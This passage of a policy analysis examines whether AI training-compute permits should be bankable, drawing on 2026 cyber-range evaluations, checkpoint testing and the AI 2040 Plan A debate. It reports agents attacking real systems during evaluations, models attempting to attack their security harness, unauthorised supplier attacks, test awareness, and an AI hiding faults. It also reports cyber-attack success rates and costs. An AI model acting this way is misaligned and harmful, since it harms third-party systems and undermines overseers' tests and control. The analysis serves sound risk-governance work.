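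As of 2026, there seems to be no public estimate of how much of the rise in Epoch's index since GPT-5 came from larger training runs. GPT-6 Astra leads the index with 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, but those figures include the cost of serving customers and don't show the size of any one run.

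The gains from reinforcement learning may also be narrower than the index implies. The three measures that sped up in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. If progress in other skills depends more on pre-training, a very large run would matter more for them.

### Saved operations gain value and saved tonnes don't

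A saved tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same harm whenever a firm emits it, but a training operation saved for ten years would add far more capability than one used today, because by then developers would know how to get more out of it.

Take the same saver, with an allowance that grows by a factor of 1.585 a year, and suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The effective compute of its year 3 run, measured against its year 0 model, is

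$$(1.585 + 1.585^2 + 1.585^3) \times 3^3 \approx 218.$$

A developer that trains every year reaches $1.585^3 \times 27 \approx 108$ in year 3, and its three models together use $4.8 + 22.6 + 107.5 \approx 135$. The saver therefore gets about 60 percent more effective compute from the same permits. The table shows the result for other rates of progress.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | What a permit saved for two years is worth | Saver's year 3 model | Yearly trainer's year 3 model | Extra effective compute from saving |
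|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 2× | 4 | 65 | 32 | 43% |
| 3× | 9 | 218 | 108 | 62% |
| 6× | 36 | 1,745 | 860 | 82% |
| 10× | 100 | 8,100 | 4,000 | 90% |

The first row is the carbon case, in which saving does not change the total. In every other row, saving raises the total, so a regulator who thought the harm from AI depended on total effective compute would still have a reason to object to one-for-one banking.

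Better algorithms also shorten the saver's lead. The saver's run is a year and a half ahead of schedule in raw operations. But if effective compute under the cap grows by a factor of $1.585 \times 3 \approx 4.8$ a year, a yearly trainer closes a twofold gap in about five and a half months. Using the slope of 0.454, if rivals have trained every year, the saver's model raises the frontier's time horizon by a factor of about 2.8 in year 3, compared with about 2.0 without any saving. If every developer had saved, the time horizon would rise more than elevenfold in one step.

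A regulator could cancel the gain in value by cutting each saved permit to a third of its worth every year. The third-year run would then be 1.25 times that year's allowance instead of 2.03 times, and the saver would use the same total effective compute as a yearly trainer. Nardo's preferred measure, which counts effective compute from the start, would also stop saved permits from gaining value, though it would leave the run at 2.03 times the allowance. Both methods depend on a good estimate of how fast algorithms improve.

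### How fast algorithms improve

Nobody has a good estimate of this yearly rate. Whitfill and his co-authors estimate about 3.5 times a year, with a 95 percent interval from about 2 to 37. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times, citing a 2024 study. Ho and colleagues get 6 times, with results from 1 to 50 across the Llama families. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates, whose error bars run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its author's best guess is 10, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

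The highest estimate, a median of 16× per year, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. Distillation helps a lot with this kind of catch-up because a developer can copy from the larger model. But it doesn't help anyone pass the largest model. A developer saving up allowances wants to do that, so the lower estimates probably fit this case better.

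*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports small-scale experiments suggesting that much of the measured algorithmic progress came from a few changes that help large runs more than small ones. The switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, made training 6.3 times as efficient at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. If that pattern holds at the size of developers' current runs, the table understates what a developer gains by saving its allowance, because the delayed run is also larger. But the experiments stopped at $10^{18}$ FLOP, and current runs are hundreds of millions of times larger.

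The same experiments suggest that progress comes in rare leaps with slow refinement in between, which gives developers another reason to save their training allowances. A firm that had saved them could wait for a breakthrough like reasoning training and then use several years' allowances on it at once, while a firm that had used its allowance every year would have only the current year's.

How fast saved permits gain value also depends on what they cover. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate that OpenAI's algorithmic efficiency grows 0.95 times as fast as its experimental compute, if compute is all that limits research. If a permit pool covered experiments too and grew by 58 percent a year, algorithmic efficiency would eventually improve only about 1.5 times a year, and a permit saved for two years would be worth a little over twice its original value instead of nine times. A scheme that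 covers only large training runs does not limit experiments, so saved permits gain value faster.

### Can testers follow the run as it climbs?

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and can test each one. A huge run passes through the capability levels that smaller models would have reached, so one could argue that it produces no jump.

How much this helps depends on how quickly a training run passes each level. Suppose the saver's run lasts 270 days, close to Epoch AI's nine-month limit, and uses compute at an even rate. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the run matches the effective compute of the developer's previous model on the second day. It passes a yearly trainer's year 1 model on day 6, the year 2 model on day 28 and the year 3 model on day 133. The yearly trainer takes three years to reach that last level. If testers began a four-week study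 of the day 6 checkpoint, the run would pass the year 2 level before they finished.

The real checkpoints would probably reach each level a little later than these dates, because a half-trained large model tends to be worse than a smaller one that finished training with the same compute.

The objection is stronger near the end of the run. Capability follows the logarithm of compute, and the last doubling of compute takes half the run, so the developer has about four and a half months to watch the model go from the yearly trainer's year 3 level to its final one. That gives the developer a real chance to stop, though the time could be shorter in practice because Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips to a run already under way.

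Post-training is a bigger problem for testers because it comes at the end and can change a model quickly. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning with about a fifth of the compute used to pre-train the underlying model. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 10 to 71 percent. Someone who tested only the pre-training checkpoints would have seen a model that could solve few of the problems. To learn what each checkpoint could become, the developer would have to post-train a copy of it, which uses compute and staff that it may want elsewhere.

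Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, tied testing to each fourfold rise in effective compute. In the run above, a fourfold rule would call for tests on about days 5, 20 and 79, then none until the end. A developer that trained once a year would cross the same three thresholds a year apart.

In 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with one built around published Risk Reports. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes reports due every three to six months that cover every publicly deployed model. They also cover models used only inside Anthropic when the company judges that these add significant risk beyond its public ones. A checkpoint not yet in use falls into neither group, though Anthropic may well test it. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* aims for independent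 outside review of the reports. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request such a review. Reviewers who see a report every few months could miss most of a 270-day climb.

A regulator could require developers to give outside testers each checkpoint and to pause until the testers finish. This would help with laboratory tests of what a model can do, but less with defences against misuse or with learning how people use a model, since the public wouldn't have it. To give everyone else as much time at each level as a growth cap does, the developer would have to release each checkpoint and wait about a year before the next, and then it would gain little from having saved its permits.

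## AI cyber capability in 2026: harm that follows the best model, and harm that adds up

The case against banking assumes that much of the risk from AI depends on the most capable model in existence. Hacking is a good place to test this because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has given successive models the same simulated attacks to carry out and published the results. AISI is a government body that tests leading models for dangerous abilities, often before release.

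### How the frontier moved in 2026

One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and then works alone.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulation that no model had finished before, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

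No one was defending either network. AISI then built harder ones in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the results in December.

| Simulated network | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
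|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and its chief executive wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

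The simulation was easier than a real break-in in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no security staff (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). But AISI thinks bigger budgets, better tools or a human guide could improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). None of this explains the gap between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably faced the same network and failed every time.

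### Why one capable model is enough

A long attack succeeds only if every step does. Suppose a model completes each of 32 steps with probability $q$, and a single failure ends the attempt. It then finishes with probability

$$p = q^{32}.$$

At $q = 0.8$ the model finishes less than one attempt in a thousand, at $q = 0.96$ more than one in four, and at $q = 0.985$ about six in ten. A steady improvement in skill therefore looks like a sudden change from almost never finishing to finishing often. Real steps differ in difficulty, and models tend to get stuck at particular ones, which can make the change sharper.

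Repetition helps only a model that can already do the whole task. If an attacker tries $n$ times, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

At $p = 0.3$, the success rate of the first Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, ten independent attempts have a 97 percent chance of at least one success, while at $p = 0$ no number of attempts will succeed. A regulator worried about such attacks should therefore care much more about whether any model has crossed the threshold than about how many models are below it.

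Thresholds are less sharp in practice. Ten failures don't prove that a model can never succeed, because a model with a 25 percent success rate has about a 6 percent chance of failing ten times in a row. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and has found that models keep getting further as it raises the limit. A patient attacker can also make up for a low success rate by paying for more attempts. A full attempt with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so a hundred attempts would cost about $8,500 and, at a 1 percent success rate, would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

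Once one model can do the task, it stays possible for as long as anyone has the model. Let $c_i$ be the capability of model $i$ and $t_i$ the date when its developer finishes it. The frontier at time $t$ is

$$M_t = \max_{i\,:\,t_i \le t} c_i.$$

This is a running maximum, the highest value reached so far, so it never falls. A model that crosses a threshold in 2026 can still be dangerous in 2030.

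The frontier could fall if a developer deleted a model, but only while the developer controls every copy. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters for anyone to download, and they can't recall the copies or stop people from removing the safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models perform about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

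So attackers generally face a delayed version of the frontier. If open models trail by $L$ months, the best model that anyone can download has capability of roughly

$$A_t \approx M_{t-L}.$$

Defenders can use those $L$ months to prepare if developers keep their closed models out of attackers' hands. The NCSC expects open models to match GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities in 2027, according to Help Net Security.

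### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI also treats cyber capability as a set of thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on severe risks, bars the company from deploying a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model rated Critical also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. It did so as a precaution and, according to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI released the model with automated monitoring and a trusted-access scheme for advanced capabilities, according to Fortune (2026).

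In August OpenAI said that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for its next model, Astra, and on 1 September it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI first opened Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and defenders in the Daybreak Blue programme were to follow.

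AISI's results fit these ratings. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, never solved Zero Energy. Both Astra models, rated Critical, solved it in every completed attempt.

The access limits had drawbacks and didn't last long in their original form. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. In November OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on general sale. OpenAI rates both as Critical. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that two weeks earlier OpenAI had let only vetted security teams use its most capable cyber model, and it describes the new models' capabilities as comparable.

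Ordinary customers didn't get all of those capabilities. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the default limits on risky requests, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. Restrictions like these can give defenders more time after a jump, but only if they withstand attempts to bypass them and no rival releases a similar model without them.

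### What the months between levels bought

Astra received its Critical rating in September, less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced in April. Defenders and developers used this time in several ways.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity testing alliance with other companies, including rival AI developers, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The companies looked for flaws before attackers could exploit them. Mythos Preview has already found thousands of serious software flaws, according to NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*. Once a software company fixes a flaw, later open models can't use it against anyone who has installed the fix.

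Governments gave advice while the danger was still limited. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint work with the NCSC on using AI to harden systems, spot intrusions and respond to attacks faster.

Developers improved their safeguards by watching how earlier ones failed. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February. When it tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber help, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of requests and Astra refused 91.5 percent. OpenAI also learned from an accident in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and it kept its largest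 planned run on hold until 28 August.

Testers used the time to build better tests. By spring, the best models succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in AISI's suite of short cyber exercises, so AISI could no longer measure the limits of their abilities. In April its simulated networks still had no defences, and a model that finished all of them could have been slightly or vastly better than the tests required.

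Suppose a developer had saved its training allowance and gone straight from a model like Opus 4.6 to one like Astra. AISI would have had only the easier networks to test it on. If OpenAI had made the same jump, it would have had to guard a Critical model with safeguards designed for a High one. The first accident with an agent of this kind would have involved a far more capable model. Software companies would still have had four to seven months before open models caught up, but in that time they would have had to fix both the flaws that a Mythos-class model can find and the harder ones that require a model like Astra to find.

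There would also have been advantages if no company had released Mythos Preview. Attackers would have had to wait longer for a model of its level, and defenders would have had more time to prepare, though without knowing what to prepare for. Open models might also take longer to catch up with a model that is further ahead. AISI cautions that its measured gap doesn't predict whether open models will match the leap made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Whether the later start would make up for the lost warning depends on how much risk each year carries under either schedule.

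Defenders' progress was also limited. In December Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of UK company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports his view that the agency's advice isn't new, but following it has become more urgent. A month of warning does little for a company that doesn't patch its systems, but the record of 2026 suggests that the months of warning were useful to companies that do, and to developers and testers.

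### Harms that grow with use

Other harms from AI depend on how much computing people do, whoever's model is best. Electricity is the simplest example. Take the 246 million chip-hours that went into training Grok 4. Assume that each chip draws 1.3 kilowatts including its server and cooling, and that gas plants supply the power and emit half a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The run then used

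$$246 \text{ million hours} \times 1.3 \text{ kW} \approx 320 \text{ million kWh}$$

and emitted about 160,000 tonnes. That is what all the installations, ships and flights in the European carbon market emit in about 75 minutes, and it warms the planet by less than a ten-millionth of a degree.

A developer would emit the same 480,000 tonnes whether it made three such runs in three years or saved its allowance for one run three times as large. The delayed run would emit less if chips became more efficient in the meantime. A single large run can strain the local grid because it draws all its power within a few months, often in one place, but banking is as harmless to the climate here as it is for a power company.

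Accidents also add up. If, hypothetically, an agent causes harm by acting outside its instructions in one run in 10,000, a million runs produce about 100 such incidents, whether people run them in one year or over five. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that in a small number of runs AISI's own agents used internet access to act against real systems, one of several such incidents across the industry.

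A more capable model doesn't necessarily have a higher accident rate. OpenAI tested whether models facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of tests, while the more capable Astra never did. But in AISI's own simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Accident rates seem to depend a lot on the situation, so a capability score isn't enough to predict them.

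Fraud and job losses are also near this end of the range. Job losses grow with the number of tasks that companies hand over to AI. Their pace matters too, because workers need time to find other jobs.

These harms come mostly from running models, not training them, so a cap on inference like Bornstein and Bedi's fits them better than a cap on training. Banking would do little harm under such a cap unless companies used many saved permits at once, the same exception as for summer ozone. If companies saved two years of permits and ran all their extra agents in one month, security teams that could handle ten incidents a week might face a hundred.

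### When both capability and use matter

Many harms fall between these two kinds. Write $u_{i,t}$ for the number of times people run model $i$ in year $t$, and $r(c)$ for the average harm done by one run of a model with capability $c$. The harm in that year is

$$R_t = \sum_i u_{i,t}\; r(c_i).$$

If $r$ hardly changes with capability, harm depends on total use, as with electricity. If $r$ is zero below a threshold and large above it, only models above the threshold cause harm. The number of runs may then matter little, because an attacker who wants one company's secrets needs to succeed only once.

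Criminals who attack many poorly protected companies, on the other hand, benefit from both capability and volume. At the list prices AISI used, $8,500 buys 100 full attempts on its simulated network with Opus 4.6, about 185 with the open model GLM-5.2, or more than 7,000 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model is the weakest of the three on this test, and 7,000 attempts with it would probably all fail against a network like Zero Energy. But if those attempts were spread across 7,000 small firms with old software and no security staff, they might do more damage than a single run of the best model.

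Costs are falling even for the most capable models. The median successful attempt on Zero Energy cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker who had the newer model without its safeguards could make about 6,000 such attempts for a million dollars. NCSC expects AI hacking tools to spread to more governments and criminal groups. It also expects a widening divide between systems whose owners keep up with the threat and a large number whose owners don't.

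Banking training permits still matters for harms that add up over many runs, because a capability jump raises the harm per run in all later use. It matters less than for a single decisive attack, because regulators and companies can also reduce the number of runs. Developers can ban users and block requests, and organisations can make attacks slower and more expensive. AISI points out that a real attacker would first have to get into the network, and would have to avoid or outpace its defenders.

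### The limits of thresholds

Compute and capability thresholds are only rough measures of risk. In 2026, the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint finished The Last Ones twice as often as the first checkpoint, without any new model release, so a regulator that rated the model once, in April, would have had an out-of-date rating within weeks.

A model's size is also an imperfect guide. In an OpenAI test of whether models could exploit recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 53.5 percent of attempts and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5 percent, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra, the larger of their two predecessors. AISI published no training compute with its results, so they show a capability threshold but not how many extra operations it takes to cross one.

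Risk also depends on safeguards, which OpenAI counts when it judges the likelihood of severe harm, so two companies could sell equally capable models with very different risks. The Critical rating also covers a wide range of abilities. OpenAI's Critical models solved Zero Energy, but Infobae reports that in an evaluation by an outside firm, Irregular, no model broke into a fully protected target and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. Tests may also become less reliable, since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested.

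This objection weakens any rule that allows or forbids a model based on a single number, but it doesn't weaken the case for small steps and may strengthen it. Regulators don't know exactly where the next dangerous level is, and AISI's own experts misjudged how long their hardest network would last. If regulators did know, they could let developers bank freely below that level. Without that knowledge, they can use the size of each step to limit how far past the level a model can land before anyone finds out. At Nardo's rate of growth, a developer that trains every year can overshoot by at most 58 percent in training compute, compared with a factor of about three to eight after two years of saving.

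## AI 2040's Plan A: whether a delayed jump is worse than a steady climb

A capability jump can also follow a slowdown that fails. The fullest public debate about this concerns Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. Plan A comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project released in July 2026 to set out what it thinks governments should do. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group doesn't predict this, and puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with its director, Daniel Kokotajlo.

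### Permits for chips and robots

By 2032 in the scenario, AIs and robots do so much of the work that the economy grows by about 85 percent a year. Governments confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, where inspectors from every side can watch it, and cap the production of robots and computing hardware. They auction the permits and pay every citizen a dividend from the proceeds, according to Buteau in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. The US cap for 2032 is 80 million robots and computing hardware equivalent to 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. The dividend rises with compute production, from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035 after allowing for falling prices, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Voters would therefore gain from a looser cap.

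The scenario's own text lets production of robots and compute grow fourfold a year, whereas Rodriguez and Cox mention a cap of one doubling a year. The fourfold figure applies to the permits. The doubling appears in a passage about economic growth and probably refers to the economy as a whole. In a supplement to the plan, quoted in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the world's stock of compute grows about fivefold a year (0.7 OOM) from 2030 to 2033, then by 26 to 100 percent a year (0.1 to 0.3 OOM) from 2034 to 2040.

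These permits limit how many machines are made but not how they are used. If a single training run could use all 5 billion H100s, in about three minutes it would use as much compute as Grok 4's training did. Other rules in the plan limit frontier capability. Both countries raise a ceiling on capability at the same rate and time, and in the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts.

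The accounts give a cap and a price but no rule on saving unused permits. Saving would matter less here than for training allowances, because chips last. The stock of chips is roughly the running total of permits that companies have used, much as the carbon dioxide problem depends on the running total of emissions. If a company receives permits for 1, 4 and 16 units in three successive years, it owns 21 units at the end whether it uses each year's permits immediately or saves them all for the third year. Saving can't raise the stock above what steady building would have produced, but it can increase the number of units added in the third year from 16 to 21.

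The permit scheme could also extend to consumer chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A's designers worry that these could become plentiful enough for someone to train a dangerous AI on them unnoticed. If production looked likely to reach about twice its current level, they would consider cap-and-trade for the chips, a redesign that makes them useless for AI training, or both.

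### Compute that piles up during a slowdown

Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, a research organisation, raises the main objection to this build-up of hardware. He thinks AIs may soon do AI research and produce better AIs, which would speed up the research again. This feedback loop is called a software-driven intelligence explosion. Plan A holds back software from about 2030 to prevent it, but lets companies keep adding compute, which Davidson calls dry tinder. If the agreement collapsed, the explosion would run on far more hardware than if nobody had slowed down.

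He estimates that total compute would be about 100 times larger by 2033 and another 100 times larger by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If compute has grown by a factor of $K$, the speed-up is therefore

$$S = 5^{\log_{10} K}.$$

A collapse in 2033 gives $K = 100$ and $S = 25$, so an explosion that would have taken a year takes about two weeks. A collapse in 2040 gives $K = 10{,}000$ and $S = 625$, which shortens a year to about 14 hours. The 2040 estimate applies the fivefold rule four times, and there's no way to know whether the rule holds that far. Kokotajlo puts the extra compute lower, at one or perhaps two orders of magnitude.

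Banned algorithms would accumulate too. Under Plan A, companies publish their new algorithms and the member countries decide which ones are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could start using all the banned ones almost at once. More countries and companies would also have enough compute to start an intelligence explosion, and each would have a reason to act before the others.

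How much this matters depends on what would happen without the plan. Davidson argues that if an intelligence explosion is coming anyway and will almost certainly kill everyone, making it faster does little additional harm. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 percent, the build-up could cause an explosion that would otherwise never have happened. The plan's supporters can't dismiss a collapse as unlikely, since one of its supplements estimates about a 50 percent chance that an international slowdown will break down or weaken badly within ten years.

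### Threatening to destroy the data centres

The AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the other country. If one country broke the agreement, the other would cut off the messages and destroy the violator's data centres. Each country would also keep a store of chips matching what it had before the deal, so that a renewed race would start from roughly the old position.

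Davidson doubts that the threat would work. Inspectors would have to detect a violation and military commanders would have to act on it within days, or the explosion might already be over. The cheated country would also have to be willing to carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation holds each country back. Here the same fear would protect the cheating country, because a rival that destroyed its data centres would expect to lose its own.

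China would have another reason to hesitate, because carrying out the threat would leave it further behind. The plan gives it about half as much compute as the United States by 2040, but its store of chips would be only a tenth the size of the American one. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which could quickly replace the data centres and by then would make up most of the physical economy.

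Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres of a country that breaks the treaty, without human approval. That would remove human hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy most of the world's compute. Voters may also oppose the sites chosen for data centres. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi quotes a critic who can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in Canada.

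Davidson leans towards the opposite plan, in which countries freeze hardware and let software improve slowly. They could add chips later if that went badly, whereas few governments would destroy chips they already had. The drawbacks are that new algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and the most efficient models may reason in ways people can't read. He isn't sure which plan is safer. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement also prefers to restrict the supply of compute and let algorithms advance, and thinks this might give us 15 to 30 more years.

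One reviewer of Plan A questions Davidson's assumption that speed is a major cause of the risk. People learn more each year about alignment, the problem of making AIs pursue the goals their developers intend. They would know more about it at the start of an explosion in 2035 than in 2030, which might matter more than how long the explosion lasts. People and AIs would also have some influence over its speed, so it might not go as fast as the hardware allowed.

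This is a good reply to the claim that a collapse must leave the world worse off than no slowdown, but it is weaker against a two-week explosion. Kokotajlo expects developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence to reassess and perhaps restart their training runs, partly because a capable AI might hide its faults until it no longer needed to. Developers could do little of that in two weeks, so the knowledge would have to be nearly complete beforehand.

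### A jump after a collapse and a jump within the rules

Banked training allowances produce a jump while the agreement is working, on a date the developer picks and without anyone breaking or repealing the rules. The jump is also much smaller than one caused by the agreement collapsing. At Nardo's growth rate of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, two years of saving doubles the size of the third year's run, whereas Davidson fears a collapse with 100 to 10,000 times the original compute.

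Governments would have to prevent the two kinds of jump in different ways. To limit the damage from a collapse, they can hold down the stock of chips or make a credible threat. Neither measure does much about banking, because a developer needs only a small part of the world's chips to use its saved allowance and breaks no rule by doing so. But legislators can remove the danger from banking by changing one clause, which is far easier than moving a country's data centres to Mongolia.

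Banking might make the scheme slightly less likely to collapse, because firms would lose their saved permits if it ended and so have a reason to defend it. This can be a real source of support for a carbon market. But an AI developer that wanted the largest possible run would gain more from repeal than its permits were worth, so banking would do little to win its support.

### Two years of progress at once

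AI Impacts asks how much better it is to make two years of progress over two years than to make none and then all of it at once. Waiting has advantages if every developer does it, because the best models are less capable during those two years than they would be under steady progress, and safety researchers have that long to work before the next model arrives.

A ban on saving allowance would lead some developers to train models they would otherwise have postponed, because a developer with doubts about its next model would have to train it by the end of the year or lose the allowance. A regulator could reduce this pressure by paying developers for allowance they hand back, which would reward waiting without giving them more allowance for a larger run later.

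A steady climb, on the other hand, gives researchers and governments intermediate models to use. Kokotajlo thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers to solve alignment by themselves, but finds it plausible that a huge population of trustworthy human-level AIs could do it in a few years. Two years without a new model would give researchers time, but only old models to study and work with. AI Impacts adds that smoother progress helps governments, standard-setters and auditors prepare, as testers and software companies did between the cyber models of 2026. A developer that waits may also be preparing a bigger jump. The AI Futures Project warns that companies under a pause might generate training data for later use.

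### How steeply the risk rises

An example with invented risk figures shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a single developer sets the frontier, its allowance grows by a factor of 1.585 a year, and its current model carries a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each year. The developer can train a model every year, or save its allowances from years 1 and 2 and spend everything in year 3 on a model with 8.1 times the compute of its current one. Year 4's allowance covers only 6.3 times the current model's compute, so the year 3 model still leads. In year 5 the allowance covers 10 times, and both paths reach the same frontier again.

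Each 0.2 OOM increase in training compute doubles the yearly risk under the steep rule and raises it by 0.1 percentage points under the gentle rule.

| Year | Steep rule, steady training | Steep rule, saving | Gentle rule, steady training | Gentle rule, saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 0.4% | 0.55% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% | 0.5% | 0.55% |
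| Total | 3.0% | 4.8% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Saving is much more dangerous than a steady climb under the steep rule and slightly safer under the gentle one. If the risk instead grows by a fixed percentage with each 0.2 OOM, the two paths are equally risky when that percentage is about 13, and saving is riskier when it is higher.

The saver's advantage under the gentle rule is fragile because the example assumes that risk depends only on the model's size, however suddenly it arrives. The advantage would disappear if poor preparation raised the saver's risk in year 3 by a sixth. It would also disappear if rivals trained every year while one developer saved. The frontier would then rise on schedule in years 1 and 2 and jump in year 3, bringing total risk to 5.2 percent under the steep rule and 1.6 percent under the gentle one, both higher than with steady training.

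Nobody has measured how fast the risk of catastrophe rises with training compute. The AI Futures Project expects the later stages of an AI takeoff to be riskier than the early ones, which favours the steep rule near dangerous levels. Far below those levels, risk may barely rise with compute, and a regulator that knew where the dangerous levels began could let developers save allowances there with little added risk.
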